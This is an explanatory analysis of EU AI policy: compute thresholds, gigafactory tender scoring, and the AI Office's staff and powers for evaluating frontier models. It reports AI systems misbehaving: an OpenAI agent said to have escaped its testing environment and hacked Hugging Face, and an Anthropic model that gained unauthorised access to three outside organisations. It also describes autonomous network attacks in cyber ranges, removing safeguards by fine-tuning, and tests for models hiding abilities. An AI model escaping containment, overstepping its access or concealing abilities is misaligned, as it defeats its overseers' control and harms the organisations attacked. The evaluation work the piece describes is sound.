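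This gap is too small to hide a 10^26 run. A single handover can bring the total to at most 1.33 × 10^25, and reaching 10^26 would take about eight more handovers, each to an independent developer. If the consortia were really working for one another, the Commission could treat the whole chain as a single model.

### Where 10^26 comes from

The 10^26 FLOP figure comes from President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and has no special status in EU law. The order required companies to report their plans and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Less than two months later, the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25, which brought GPT-4 within the presumption of systemic risk.

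The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The AI Act has no equivalent, so the DNA model that would probably fall outside the EU's general-purpose rules would have been reportable in the United States. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California and New York both set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than that amount and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later aligned with California's law, uses the same compute threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. A European public laboratory that offered a 10^26 model in these states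 would probably have too little revenue to face the heaviest duties. In the EU, revenue doesn't affect whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk.

### How well compute tracks danger

Compute is a reasonable first filter, since nobody has built a leading general-purpose model without a lot of it. But a fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, both including models that don't pose systemic risk and missing models that do.

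The main reason is that training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range roughly five to fourteen). If that rate held, a 10^25 FLOP training run in mid-2028 would match one that needed about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP with mid-2023 methods. The estimate covers only initial training on text, up to 2023, so projecting it to 2028 is a guess, but even the slowest rate in the range would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20.

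By the end of 2024, developers were training capable models with less compute than the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. The presumption doesn't apply to V3, but it would apply to a weaker model trained inefficiently with four times as much compute.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger parent, widens the gap. The student's developer must count the compute used to generate answers that are not public, but not the compute used to train the parent. If a parent with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text, that adds only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total, even if training the parent took 10^27. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from R1 could beat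 o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on several tests of mathematics and coding.

The compute count captures reinforcement learning better, since that training updates the model's parameters. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, the American company xAI reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. But an operation spent producing a practice answer doesn't necessarily add as much ability as one spent reading text, so two models with equal totals can differ considerably depending on how their developers divided compute between the two kinds of training.

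The training compute total excludes compute used to run the model. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they can write out more intermediate steps, and a user can run many copies and keep the best answer. A gigafactory could therefore run a trained model on thousands of chips to get better answers without adding to the total.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold can still serve as a trigger for a closer look. But it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, so a public funder shouldn't assume that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is safe.

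### A 10^26 model behind the frontier

By mid-2025, the largest training runs already exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Leading developers disclose little about their newer models, so figures for 2026 involve extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 took at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the largest of mid-2029 would take more than 10^29, over a thousand times as much as the European run. If compute only doubled each year from mid-2025, the largest run of mid-2029 would still use about 80 times as much as the European run.

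Some people would conclude that such a model adds little risk, because criminals would prefer a better one and similar open models would probably be in circulation already. Defenders would also have better models, and would have had years to fix the software flaws that a model of this quality could find. On this view, heavy duties would mainly slow a European newcomer, which was the French and German concern about the threshold.

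The opposing view is that a model's capabilities can harm people whether or not another model is more capable. Because methods improve, a 10^26 run in 2029 would produce a far more capable model than the same run today. The next table converts the 2029 run into compute at mid-2025 efficiency and estimates when the leaders reached the same level. The estimate starts from Grok 4 and assumes that the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year.

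| Time for efficiency to double | A 10^26 run in mid-2029, at mid-2025 efficiency | Comparable to the leaders of |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7.8 × 10^28 | early 2027 |
| 8 months | 6.4 × 10^27 | mid-2026 |
| 14 months | 1.1 × 10^27 | late 2025 |

These dates are rough, and they rest on the generous assumption that the European team knows every method the leaders know. Even so, the middle row is worrying. The open letter that Uuk describes argues that the 2026 models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks. If that is right, a model three years behind the frontier could have those abilities too, and the EU's current plans favour publishing the weights.

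Publishing a model changes how its risks compare with those of better models. The companies that run the leading models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls don't work on a copy that somebody runs at home with the safeguards trained away. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. But such an order can't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. Those copies may also become more dangerous over time as users find better tools and run them for longer.

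Which side is right probably depends on the danger. A model that lags behind the frontier poses less risk of cyberattacks, because defenders have had time to patch their software, though hospitals and small firms often patch late. The lag reduces the risk from biological weapons much less. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be about as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, unless governments had built up defences in the meantime, which takes longer than updating software.

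There is a strong case for examining a model trained with 10^26 FLOP even if it is three years behind the frontier, but a weaker one for imposing every systemic-risk duty on it. The deciding comparison is with the open models available on the day of release. If the European model would be the best open model in some dangerous field, the developer would have to find that out before publishing it.

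## What model evaluation requires and what the EU can do now

The EU can now legally demand access to a powerful AI model and test it, but it is short of the people and ready-made tests that a good evaluation needs. The AI Office's safety unit had a little over 40 people in spring 2026, and the Office buys much of its testing expertise from contractors. So the fourth premise, that the EU lacks the capacity to evaluate a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, is mostly right for now, though new contracts and recruitment could change that.

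### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator first needs specialists in each type of risk, because the risks have little in common. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, but not whether its attack on a computer network would work. The evaluator also needs engineers who know how to get the best work out of a model. If the testers write clumsy instructions or stop the model too early, it will look safer than it is.

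Those people need test methods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), an invitation to a workshop for evaluation experts, covers tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to trick the model into helping them. In an uplift study, researchers typically give two groups of volunteers the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, and let only one group use the model. The difference in results shows how much the model helps someone who would otherwise rely on books and web searches. White-box tests examine the model's internal calculations, for example for signs that it is hiding an ability. Uplift studies can take weeks because they depend on people, whereas an automated quiz can take minutes.

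Evaluators have had few agreed standards to follow. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), most of them at the American research organisation RAND, found that no standards existed to promote the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified the outside evaluators that developers hire should be.

Evaluators also need access to two versions of the model. To measure its abilities, they need a version with the safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. They need the version that the public will use in order to test whether the safeguards work. Testing without safeguards matters more for a model with open weights, because users can remove many of the safeguards themselves.

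Testing a model takes much less computing power than training it. A model with 280 billion parameters, a plausible size for a training run of 10^26 operations, takes up about 280 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model, and costs €480 a day at €2.50 per chip-hour. Removing the model's safeguards by training it on a billion tokens of examples would take about 1,200 chip-hours, or €3,000. Even 1,000 server-days would cost less than half a million euros, about 0.3 percent of a €175 million training run. Tests in which many copies of a model work for days cost more, but computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing.

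Secure facilities protect against models escaping and thieves getting in. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Evaluators who ask a model to attack computer systems therefore need a well-isolated network. Tests for weapons risks may also involve secret information, so some staff need security clearance and secure storage.

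Finally, an evaluator without legal powers depends on the developer's goodwill, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

### The UK's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's models that shows how these parts fit together. AISI, a research organisation inside the government's technology department, measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own.

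The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier ranges, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that result in April and then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

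The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on this network to find out whether a model could discover and use a route of attack by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The testers switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results don't apply to the public versions.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
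|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are informative even though the sample is small. If the model's true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve independent runs only about one time in twenty. The true rate in this setting is therefore probably higher than 78 percent.

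Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test setting. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two separately. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test could show.

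In a separate test by the security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded every time at small network attack tasks but avoided detection only 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An alert security team might therefore have caught some of the attacks that worked in Zero Energy.

Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Yet the same model beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be right, since the targets differed and the models AISI tested had a head start. But an official who saw only one result would have judged the model differently depending on which one it was, and it takes expertise to decide which target is more like a real hospital or bank.

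### Cheap to run, slow to build

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs used about $6,700 of model time. Paying the people who spent five months designing and securing the network must have cost many times as much. A regulator with plenty of chips would still have needed range designers to do this test.

Constantin dates the GPT-6.2 Astra runs to 10–13 November, before the model's release, and OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November. Twelve runs of median length add up to about 185 hours, nearly twice the 96 hours in those four days, so AISI must have run several at once. It could work that fast because the range already existed, whereas an agency that started building one when the model arrived would have finished months after the model's release.

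AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer, but the models beat it the first time it was used. The test will still be useful for comparing weaker models, such as a European one some way behind the frontier, but AISI needs a harder one for the strongest. A test can become too easy within months, so evaluation capacity can't be a one-off purchase, and somebody has to keep making new tests.

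### The AI Office's people

In spring 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

The Office's safety tender covers five kinds of risk. If the unit divided 40 people equally among them, each kind would get eight, including managers and legal and administrative staff. Cybersecurity experience helps with a test like Zero Energy but much less with judging advice about pathogens.

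According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for AI regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available across the two in 2027. That would increase their staff by more than half, but the posts are contract positions, and private AI companies can pay far more for the same skills.

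The Office's work is growing too. Besides models, it now oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some of the new staff will presumably work on chatbots and search engines rather than on tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which supports its enforcement work and first met in the summer of 2026. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the adviser's job as broad, covering model testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption. It also mentions a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI developers, which could alert the Office to problems its own tests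 would miss.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, contributes studies on how to classify and test models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. These bodies add knowledge, but an advisory panel can't keep a cyber range running, and the Joint Research Centre and ENISA both work on other subjects besides AI.

### The €9 million tender

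To fill some of the gaps, the AI Office put out a tender for technical help with AI safety. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes six lots. Five cover different risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes

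The sixth provides support across all of them for testing agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

The Office wants contractors to help with its enforcement tasks, especially assessing risks, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The contractors first hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability would be worrying. They then develop evaluation tools, including new ones that the Commission will keep private. This secrecy helps prevent developers from training models to answer the test questions.

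The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will provide the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. One member, SecureBio (2026), is developing the biological tests and had already won a contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other members include SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights. The Office chose the consultancy Technopolis Group for sociotechnical risks, and the group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* describes risk models and tailored evaluations to support enforcement of the AI Act.

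These contracts buy the right kind of work. In the CBRN field, where the Office's own staff are probably weakest, it has hired people who already build such tests for another government. The contracts also make the EU partly dependent on a small group of specialists who have other clients. If several governments urgently needed to assess the same new model, they might all need the same specialists at once.

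The tender's €9 million is small for the task. If the Commission divided it equally, each lot would get €1.5 million, enough to employ ten specialists for one year at an assumed €150,000 each, with nothing left for equipment. The tender is worth about 5 percent of the estimated €175 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

### Mythos and the limits of an offer

In spring 2026 the AI Office couldn't yet compel a company to give it access to a model, and this became a political problem when Claude Mythos arrived. AISI had already tested the model and reported the results in April, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to it. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. In her answer, Virkkunen gave the staffing figures and added that model access, where necessary,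 would become mandatory in August.

Pisonero Hernández mentions only the offer to ENISA, not a completed evaluation. ENISA's main job is to help defend European networks, and it could use a model that finds software flaws without assessing the model's own risks. So access for ENISA would not by itself have given the AI Office what AISI had.

The EU was behind Britain in testing Mythos, but that doesn't show that Anthropic shut the EU out. A prepared institute with a record of careful testing can offer a developer a second opinion before release. AISI has relied on this kind of cooperation with developers since the British government founded it in 2023. An agency without its own tests has less to offer and will find it harder to specify the access it needs.

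### The new powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has no longer had to wait for providers to offer access to their models. Christoph explains how the office's powers build on one another.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | When or how |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At any point in its supervision |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code | If the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk |
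| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Impose fines | For breaking the rules or refusing a request |

Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider to learn about its internal tests and safeguards. If a provider offers to fix a systemic risk during a dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

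Article 92 seems broad enough to cover a version of a model without safeguards, although it doesn't mention one explicitly. A provider could argue about this for weeks, so the Office should settle the point before it has an urgent case.

Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access at 1 percent of turnover, but Article 101 applies the general limit to both refusals, which is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A non-profit laboratory has little turnover, so its maximum fine for a publicly trained model would normally be €15 million.

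The Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

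In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (full statement in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny relays that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. The requests again covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, so they were probably part of the August round.

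These are quick first steps for a new regulator, but they all concern documents, which lawyers and policy staff can largely handle. Testing a model under Article 92 would demand much more of the safety unit's 40 people.

The scope of these powers is also uncertain. The October requests concerned two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If the Act does not cover a model that misbehaves during internal tests, the Office could lack access when a dangerous ability first appears.

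The Office also still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will turn to formal powers if they fail, according to Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Dialogues suit a cooperative provider, but they take time, and a provider can release a model's weights in an afternoon.

### How many people would be enough?

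The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. It found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate.

If all 71 people in the two units count towards that total, the posts planned for 2027 would bring the number to about 111, closing a little under half of the gap to 160. If only the safety unit counts, the Office would have to grow fourfold. The regulation unit also handles matters unrelated to general-purpose models, so the gap is probably between these two estimates.

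Whether 160 is a sensible target depends mostly on how many providers the Office has to supervise. Some of the work stays the same however many there are, since one team can build biological tests for every model. The rest grows with each provider, because somebody has to read its documents and follow up on incidents. A rough formula is:

staff = risk areas × people per area + providers × people per provider

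If each of five risk areas needs twelve staff and each provider needs another three, the total is 105 staff for 15 providers and 150 for 30. The people who drafted the code of practice's safety chapter assumed there would be 5 to 15 providers. On these assumptions, the 111 staff expected after the next round of hiring would be enough, provided they all worked on general-purpose models. If the number of providers doubles to 30, Pour Demain's figure looks about right. But twelve people per risk area may well be too few if each team has to build something like Zero Energy every few months.

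Britain's AISI reported a 2025 budget of about £66 million a year (around €75 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers. The 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit cost about €5 million a year, assuming €120,000 per person. Even if the Commission spent the whole €9 million tender in one year, the tender and staff costs together would be less than a fifth of AISI's budget.

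The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. AISI also pays for research on making AI safer, and the AI Office can use other parts of the Commission. The Office can also impose fines and order a recall, which AISI can't. But for the narrower job of finding out what a model can do, Britain had at least twice the specialists and several times the money.

### Can providers and hired experts do the work?

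A defender of the EU's approach would say that the AI Office doesn't need to be another AISI. The Act makes providers responsible for evaluating their own models, and the largest ones do so extensively. OpenAI describes many internal and external attempts to get around GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and it repeats earlier attacks to check that they no longer work. OpenAI reports that in tests of this kind the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could read such results, ask questions and repeat only the most important tests. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues propose reserving the most expensive tests for the most capable models, which would reduce the work further.

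This is a good argument against duplicating everything, but the Office still needs people who can tell whether a provider's test was any good and which of its weaknesses to worry about. OpenAI chose the requests behind the 91.5 percent figure, and the result would be lower if real attackers were more inventive. About one request in twelve also got through, and an attacker can keep trying.

Relying on the provider also works less well for a publicly trained European model. OpenAI has tested many generations of models and can pay firms such as Irregular to check its work. A new consortium might have excellent engineers but nobody who has run a biological uplift study. It would need more outside help than OpenAI, and its funders may not have budgeted for it.

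Hiring outside experts is a sound idea, and AISI does it too. SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and DSIT sought an outside partner for research and tests in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). But AISI has enough specialists of its own to tell contractors what it wants and notice when they get something wrong. The AI Office probably has enough specialists to do this in cybersecurity, and a few good appointments in each of the other fields could give it the same ability there.

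Contractors also need terms that protect their independence. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer again has a reason to judge its model leniently. The AI Office's workshop on independence covered evaluators hired by providers and expressly excluded the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92. The Office has also organised a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work closely with a developer. This could give evaluators much better access but make them somewhat less independent of the company.

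Sharing work with other governments would save money. The EU belongs to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. If AISI lent the AI Office a cyber range, the Office could skip months of building. The Office would still need staff to run the range and a secure place to host it, and AISI would have to trust the Office with a test that loses much of its value once developers have seen it.

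The Office could easily obtain a European model with open weights, since the consortium could hand over a copy before publication. The Office would then need a team that could start within days. For cybersecurity and CBRN, it might assemble one from its own staff and FAR.AI's consortium. Today, it probably could not evaluate all five risks to AISI's standard in the week or two before a release.

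## Whether evaluation is planned alongside the compute

The fifth premise, that the EU isn't planning evaluation alongside the compute, is largely true of the gigafactory tender. EuroHPC JU will score bids on security, legal compliance and safety tools for users, but not on whether anyone could test a powerful model trained at the site. There is less evidence from other EU plans. There are also good reasons to keep most testing away from the companies that run the machines.

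### How bids earn their points

Half of a bid's final score comes from an assessment of its technical quality, impact and finances, a quarter from size and services, and a quarter from price. The table shows how many of the final 100 points each part contributes after weighting.

| What EuroHPC JU scores | Points on its own scale | Points in the final 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Site, power, computers and network | 24 | 4.8 |
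| Objectives, work plan and supply chain | 24 | 4.8 |
| Quality of service, cybersecurity and trustworthiness | 15 | 3 |
| Speed in training and inference | 15 | 3 |
| Consortium's experience and governance | 12 | 2.4 |
| Energy and sustainability | 10 | 2 |
| Impact on European AI and sovereignty | 100 | 10 |
| Financial feasibility | 100 | 20 |
| Number of chips | 50 | 12.5 |
| Layers 1 and 2 (hardware and development tools) | 25 | 6.25 |
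| Layer 3 (hosted models, guardrails and audit tools) | 25 | 6.25 |
| Price | 100 | 25 |

"Trustworthiness" shares 15 points with user support and cybersecurity, and a bid needs at least 9 of them to stay in the contest. Under "trustworthiness", EuroHPC JU lists a system for managing information security, encryption, a plan for switching to codes that quantum computers can't break, and isolated environments for sensitive work. These measures help to make a computing centre trustworthy, but they don't address the safety of a model trained there, which could still be very good at attacking power grids.

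The tender's "benchmarks" measure the machine by how long it takes to train a standard model to a set quality, how busy the chips stay and how quickly a finished model answers. The word is misleading here too, because AI researchers often use it for tests of what a model can do.

Under the scoring guidance, experts will judge whether a site's software is ready for the next generation of complex applications, "including AI frontier models". A bidder can therefore earn credit for making such models easier to build.

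The entry requirements are also about data centres. A consortium must have an average annual turnover above €200 million, recent experience building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, and a record of selling AI computing to varied customers. The requirements don't call for anyone who has tested a model for dangerous abilities.

A consortium could still volunteer to report very large training runs, since each bid must describe how the consortium will handle public-interest oversight. But that description is one part of a heading worth 2.4 final points, while raising the first phase of a large site from 40,000 to 70,000 H100-equivalents earns 5.

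### Safety tools for users

The tender comes closest to addressing model safety in Layer 3, the ready-made AI services, where bidders can earn up to 25 points for eight kinds of service. Five concern the models themselves, such as hosted models, interfaces for particular fields and support for agents. The other three are guardrails, "safety compliance tools" and audit mechanisms that fit the AI Act. EuroHPC JU sets no weights within the 25 points. If the experts counted all eight equally, the three safety items would be worth about 2.3 of the final 100 points.

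A town council that wants an assistant to answer questions about housing benefit needs a guardrail to block abusive or irrelevant replies, a compliance tool to help prepare the documents the law requires, and an audit mechanism to record what the assistant told each resident. Few towns could build these themselves.

Evaluators of a frontier model need to find out what it could do for someone who wants to cause harm. They have to switch the guardrails off to do this, because a guardrail protects only the service it is attached to.

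Independence also matters because the gigafactory sells the tools and the customer decides how to use them, and both would rather the tests find no problems. An outside evaluator with access to the model can choose tests that the developer hasn't prepared for. EuroHPC JU will also judge the services partly on ease of use, which is sensible for users such as a small town but has little to do with finding hidden dangers.

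The tools could still help evaluators a little. Records of people's attempts to get around a guardrail would give them realistic attacks to copy. The equipment that serves a hosted model to the council could also serve an unreleased one to a testing team if someone arranged it.

### What the oversight rules would reveal

EuroHPC JU requires every project to comply with the AI Act, but this adds little because the consortium has to obey the Act anyway and the Act's duties for powerful models fall on the model's provider. The requirement matters most for the AI services the consortium itself sells. A consortium could comply fully while a tenant trained a 10^26 FLOP model and failed to notify the Commission.

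User screening is more demanding. The operator must check requests for access to any part of the site, including requests from end users of capacity that a big cloud company rents and resells. If an agreement with a non-EU organisation might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests, the site's Public Governance Body must approve it first. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), preliminary slides from June, limited users to "like-minded countries", but the July specifications open the sites to users worldwide, subject to screening.

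Customer checks are mainly meant to keep out hostile foreign users. A European consortium with public funding should pass them easily, so the developer most likely to train a public frontier model is also among the least likely to attract attention. Even with a careful check, the operator learns only who the customer is and perhaps what it plans to do, because the customer uses the chips and trains its model after the check.

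The Public Governance Body consists of representatives of the Commission and the states that fund the gigafactory, according to EuroHPC JU. Besides approving major changes, it will regularly monitor the types of user at the site and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it can suggest further measures.

"Types of user" is a coarse category. The body could learn that a site serves twelve start-ups, five universities and two cloud companies without learning that one start-up used a fifth of its computing hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about a fifth of the hours that the smallest site classed as large can supply in a year. A run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would use only 2 percent, which could be mistaken for ordinary use.

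How much public bodies would know about a 10^26 run depends on who pays for it.

| Who trains the model | What public bodies would know |
|---|---|
| A European consortium using publicly bought time | The approximate size and dates, because they allocate the hours |
| A European company paying market prices | The type of customer, while the operator knows the hours |
| A start-up renting from an American cloud company inside the site | The type of customer, while the cloud company may be the only one that knows which jobs are running |

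The publicly trained model is the easiest case. A state that asks the operator for an undivided block of chips for a large run knows about the run before it starts, although it still won't know what the finished model can do.

For the two commercial cases, much of the information will exist even if public bodies never see it. Layer 1 includes user accounting, so an operator should be able to tell how many chip-hours each direct customer has used. The AI Office can't demand those records from the operator, because Article 91 of the AI Act covers requests to the model's provider, not to the company that rented out the chips. It would have to ask the provider, whose compute estimate is what the Office wants to check.

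### Evaluator time, large runs and model weights

The tender specifications set aside no computing time for evaluators and do not require anyone to report large training runs. They do protect model weights, but mainly as a customer's property.

Besides the specifications, bidders accept a model framework contract and a model for the first specific contract, which EuroHPC JU lists as Annex 3. The framework contract includes the service-level terms and a clause on third-country access, and a reporting duty would fit naturally beside them. Operators could therefore still have to report, even though the specifications don't mention it.

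Reserving computing time for evaluators would take up little of the EU's share. EuroHPC JU divides the publicly bought hours by layer of service, not by purpose, so the AI Office could ask for some of that share. At a large site in the first phase, the EU's share includes about 48 million hours of Layer 2 time over five years. Running an eight-chip server for 1,000 days would use 192,000 of those hours, or 0.4 percent. Without a reservation, evaluators would have to compete with scientists and start-ups for time, possibly in the same week that a developer wanted to publish.

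The protection of weights is more substantial. EuroHPC JU wants customers to be certain that their data and models stay under their exclusive control and outside foreign jurisdiction. It asks for end-to-end encryption where appropriate, logs that reveal tampering, and either certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan to get certified. It also asks for segregated environments, which can include zones cut off from outside networks, with their own keys and monitoring.

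Such a zone could also give evaluators the isolated network they need for hacking tests. But EuroHPC JU doesn't require the sites to handle formally classified information, so tests of weapons knowledge that rely on it would probably have to happen elsewhere.

The protection has gaps for a very dangerous model. A certificate shows that a company manages its security methodically, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Stronger measures apply to sensitive workloads such as defence research. It isn't clear whether training a general-purpose model would count as sensitive, because nobody knows at the start of training how good the model will be at hacking. A large cloud company inside the site may also keep control of its own capacity and make its own arrangements for the weights stored there.

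### The other EU plans

The tender implements Regulation 2026/150, which lawmakers clearly wrote with AI rules in mind. The Council of the EU opened the draft's recitals with the AI Act and credited the EU with "setting guardrails". Recitals explain why lawmakers acted, but they don't by themselves oblige anyone to test a model. In the tender, the regulation's selection criterion of "security and trustworthiness" became the 15-point heading about service and cybersecurity.

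When the European Commission proposed the regulation, it said gigafactories were in the public interest because Europe needed the computing infrastructure for the next generation of models to be "developed, implemented and put into application" there. Developing a model arguably includes testing it, but developers do that testing themselves, and the public interest in an independent check is separate.

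The Commission's 2025 *AI Continent Action Plan* combined computing with help on regulation. It announced a service desk where companies can ask how the AI Act applies to them. This is the same kind of help as the compliance tools in Layer 3, and it is most useful to small firms that want to follow the law.

A smaller programme deals with the existing AI Factories. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a three-year coordination project with an indicative budget of €25 million, of which the EU pays up to half. One of its aims is to "promote trustworthiness and compliance". The work consists of three tasks:

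- coordinating the factories and antennas, with common service standards
- connecting their data laboratories so that organisations can share data and tools
- running a European service that supplies open web data

None of these tasks is model testing, but the first could make testing easier. If all 19 factories offered the same service on the same terms, an evaluator who had learned to use one factory could move to another when that one was full. The third task would help people train models, since models are trained mainly on web text.

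The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which have a budget of more than €220 million, let companies try out AI products for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities in realistic conditions. They show that the EU can plan and pay for testing when it wants to. But a facility that tests fruit-picking robots is not staffed or designed to test whether a language model could help make a pathogen.

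The 2028–2034 budget is harder to judge because governments are still negotiating it. Broadly, the Commission pays its permanent officials from the administrative part of the EU budget and buys computing time and outside expertise through spending programmes. Governments could therefore approve the gigafactory money in full and limit funding for the AI Office's staff without comparing the two. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act commits the Commission to giving the Office adequate resources, but doesn't tie those resources to the number or size of gigafactories.

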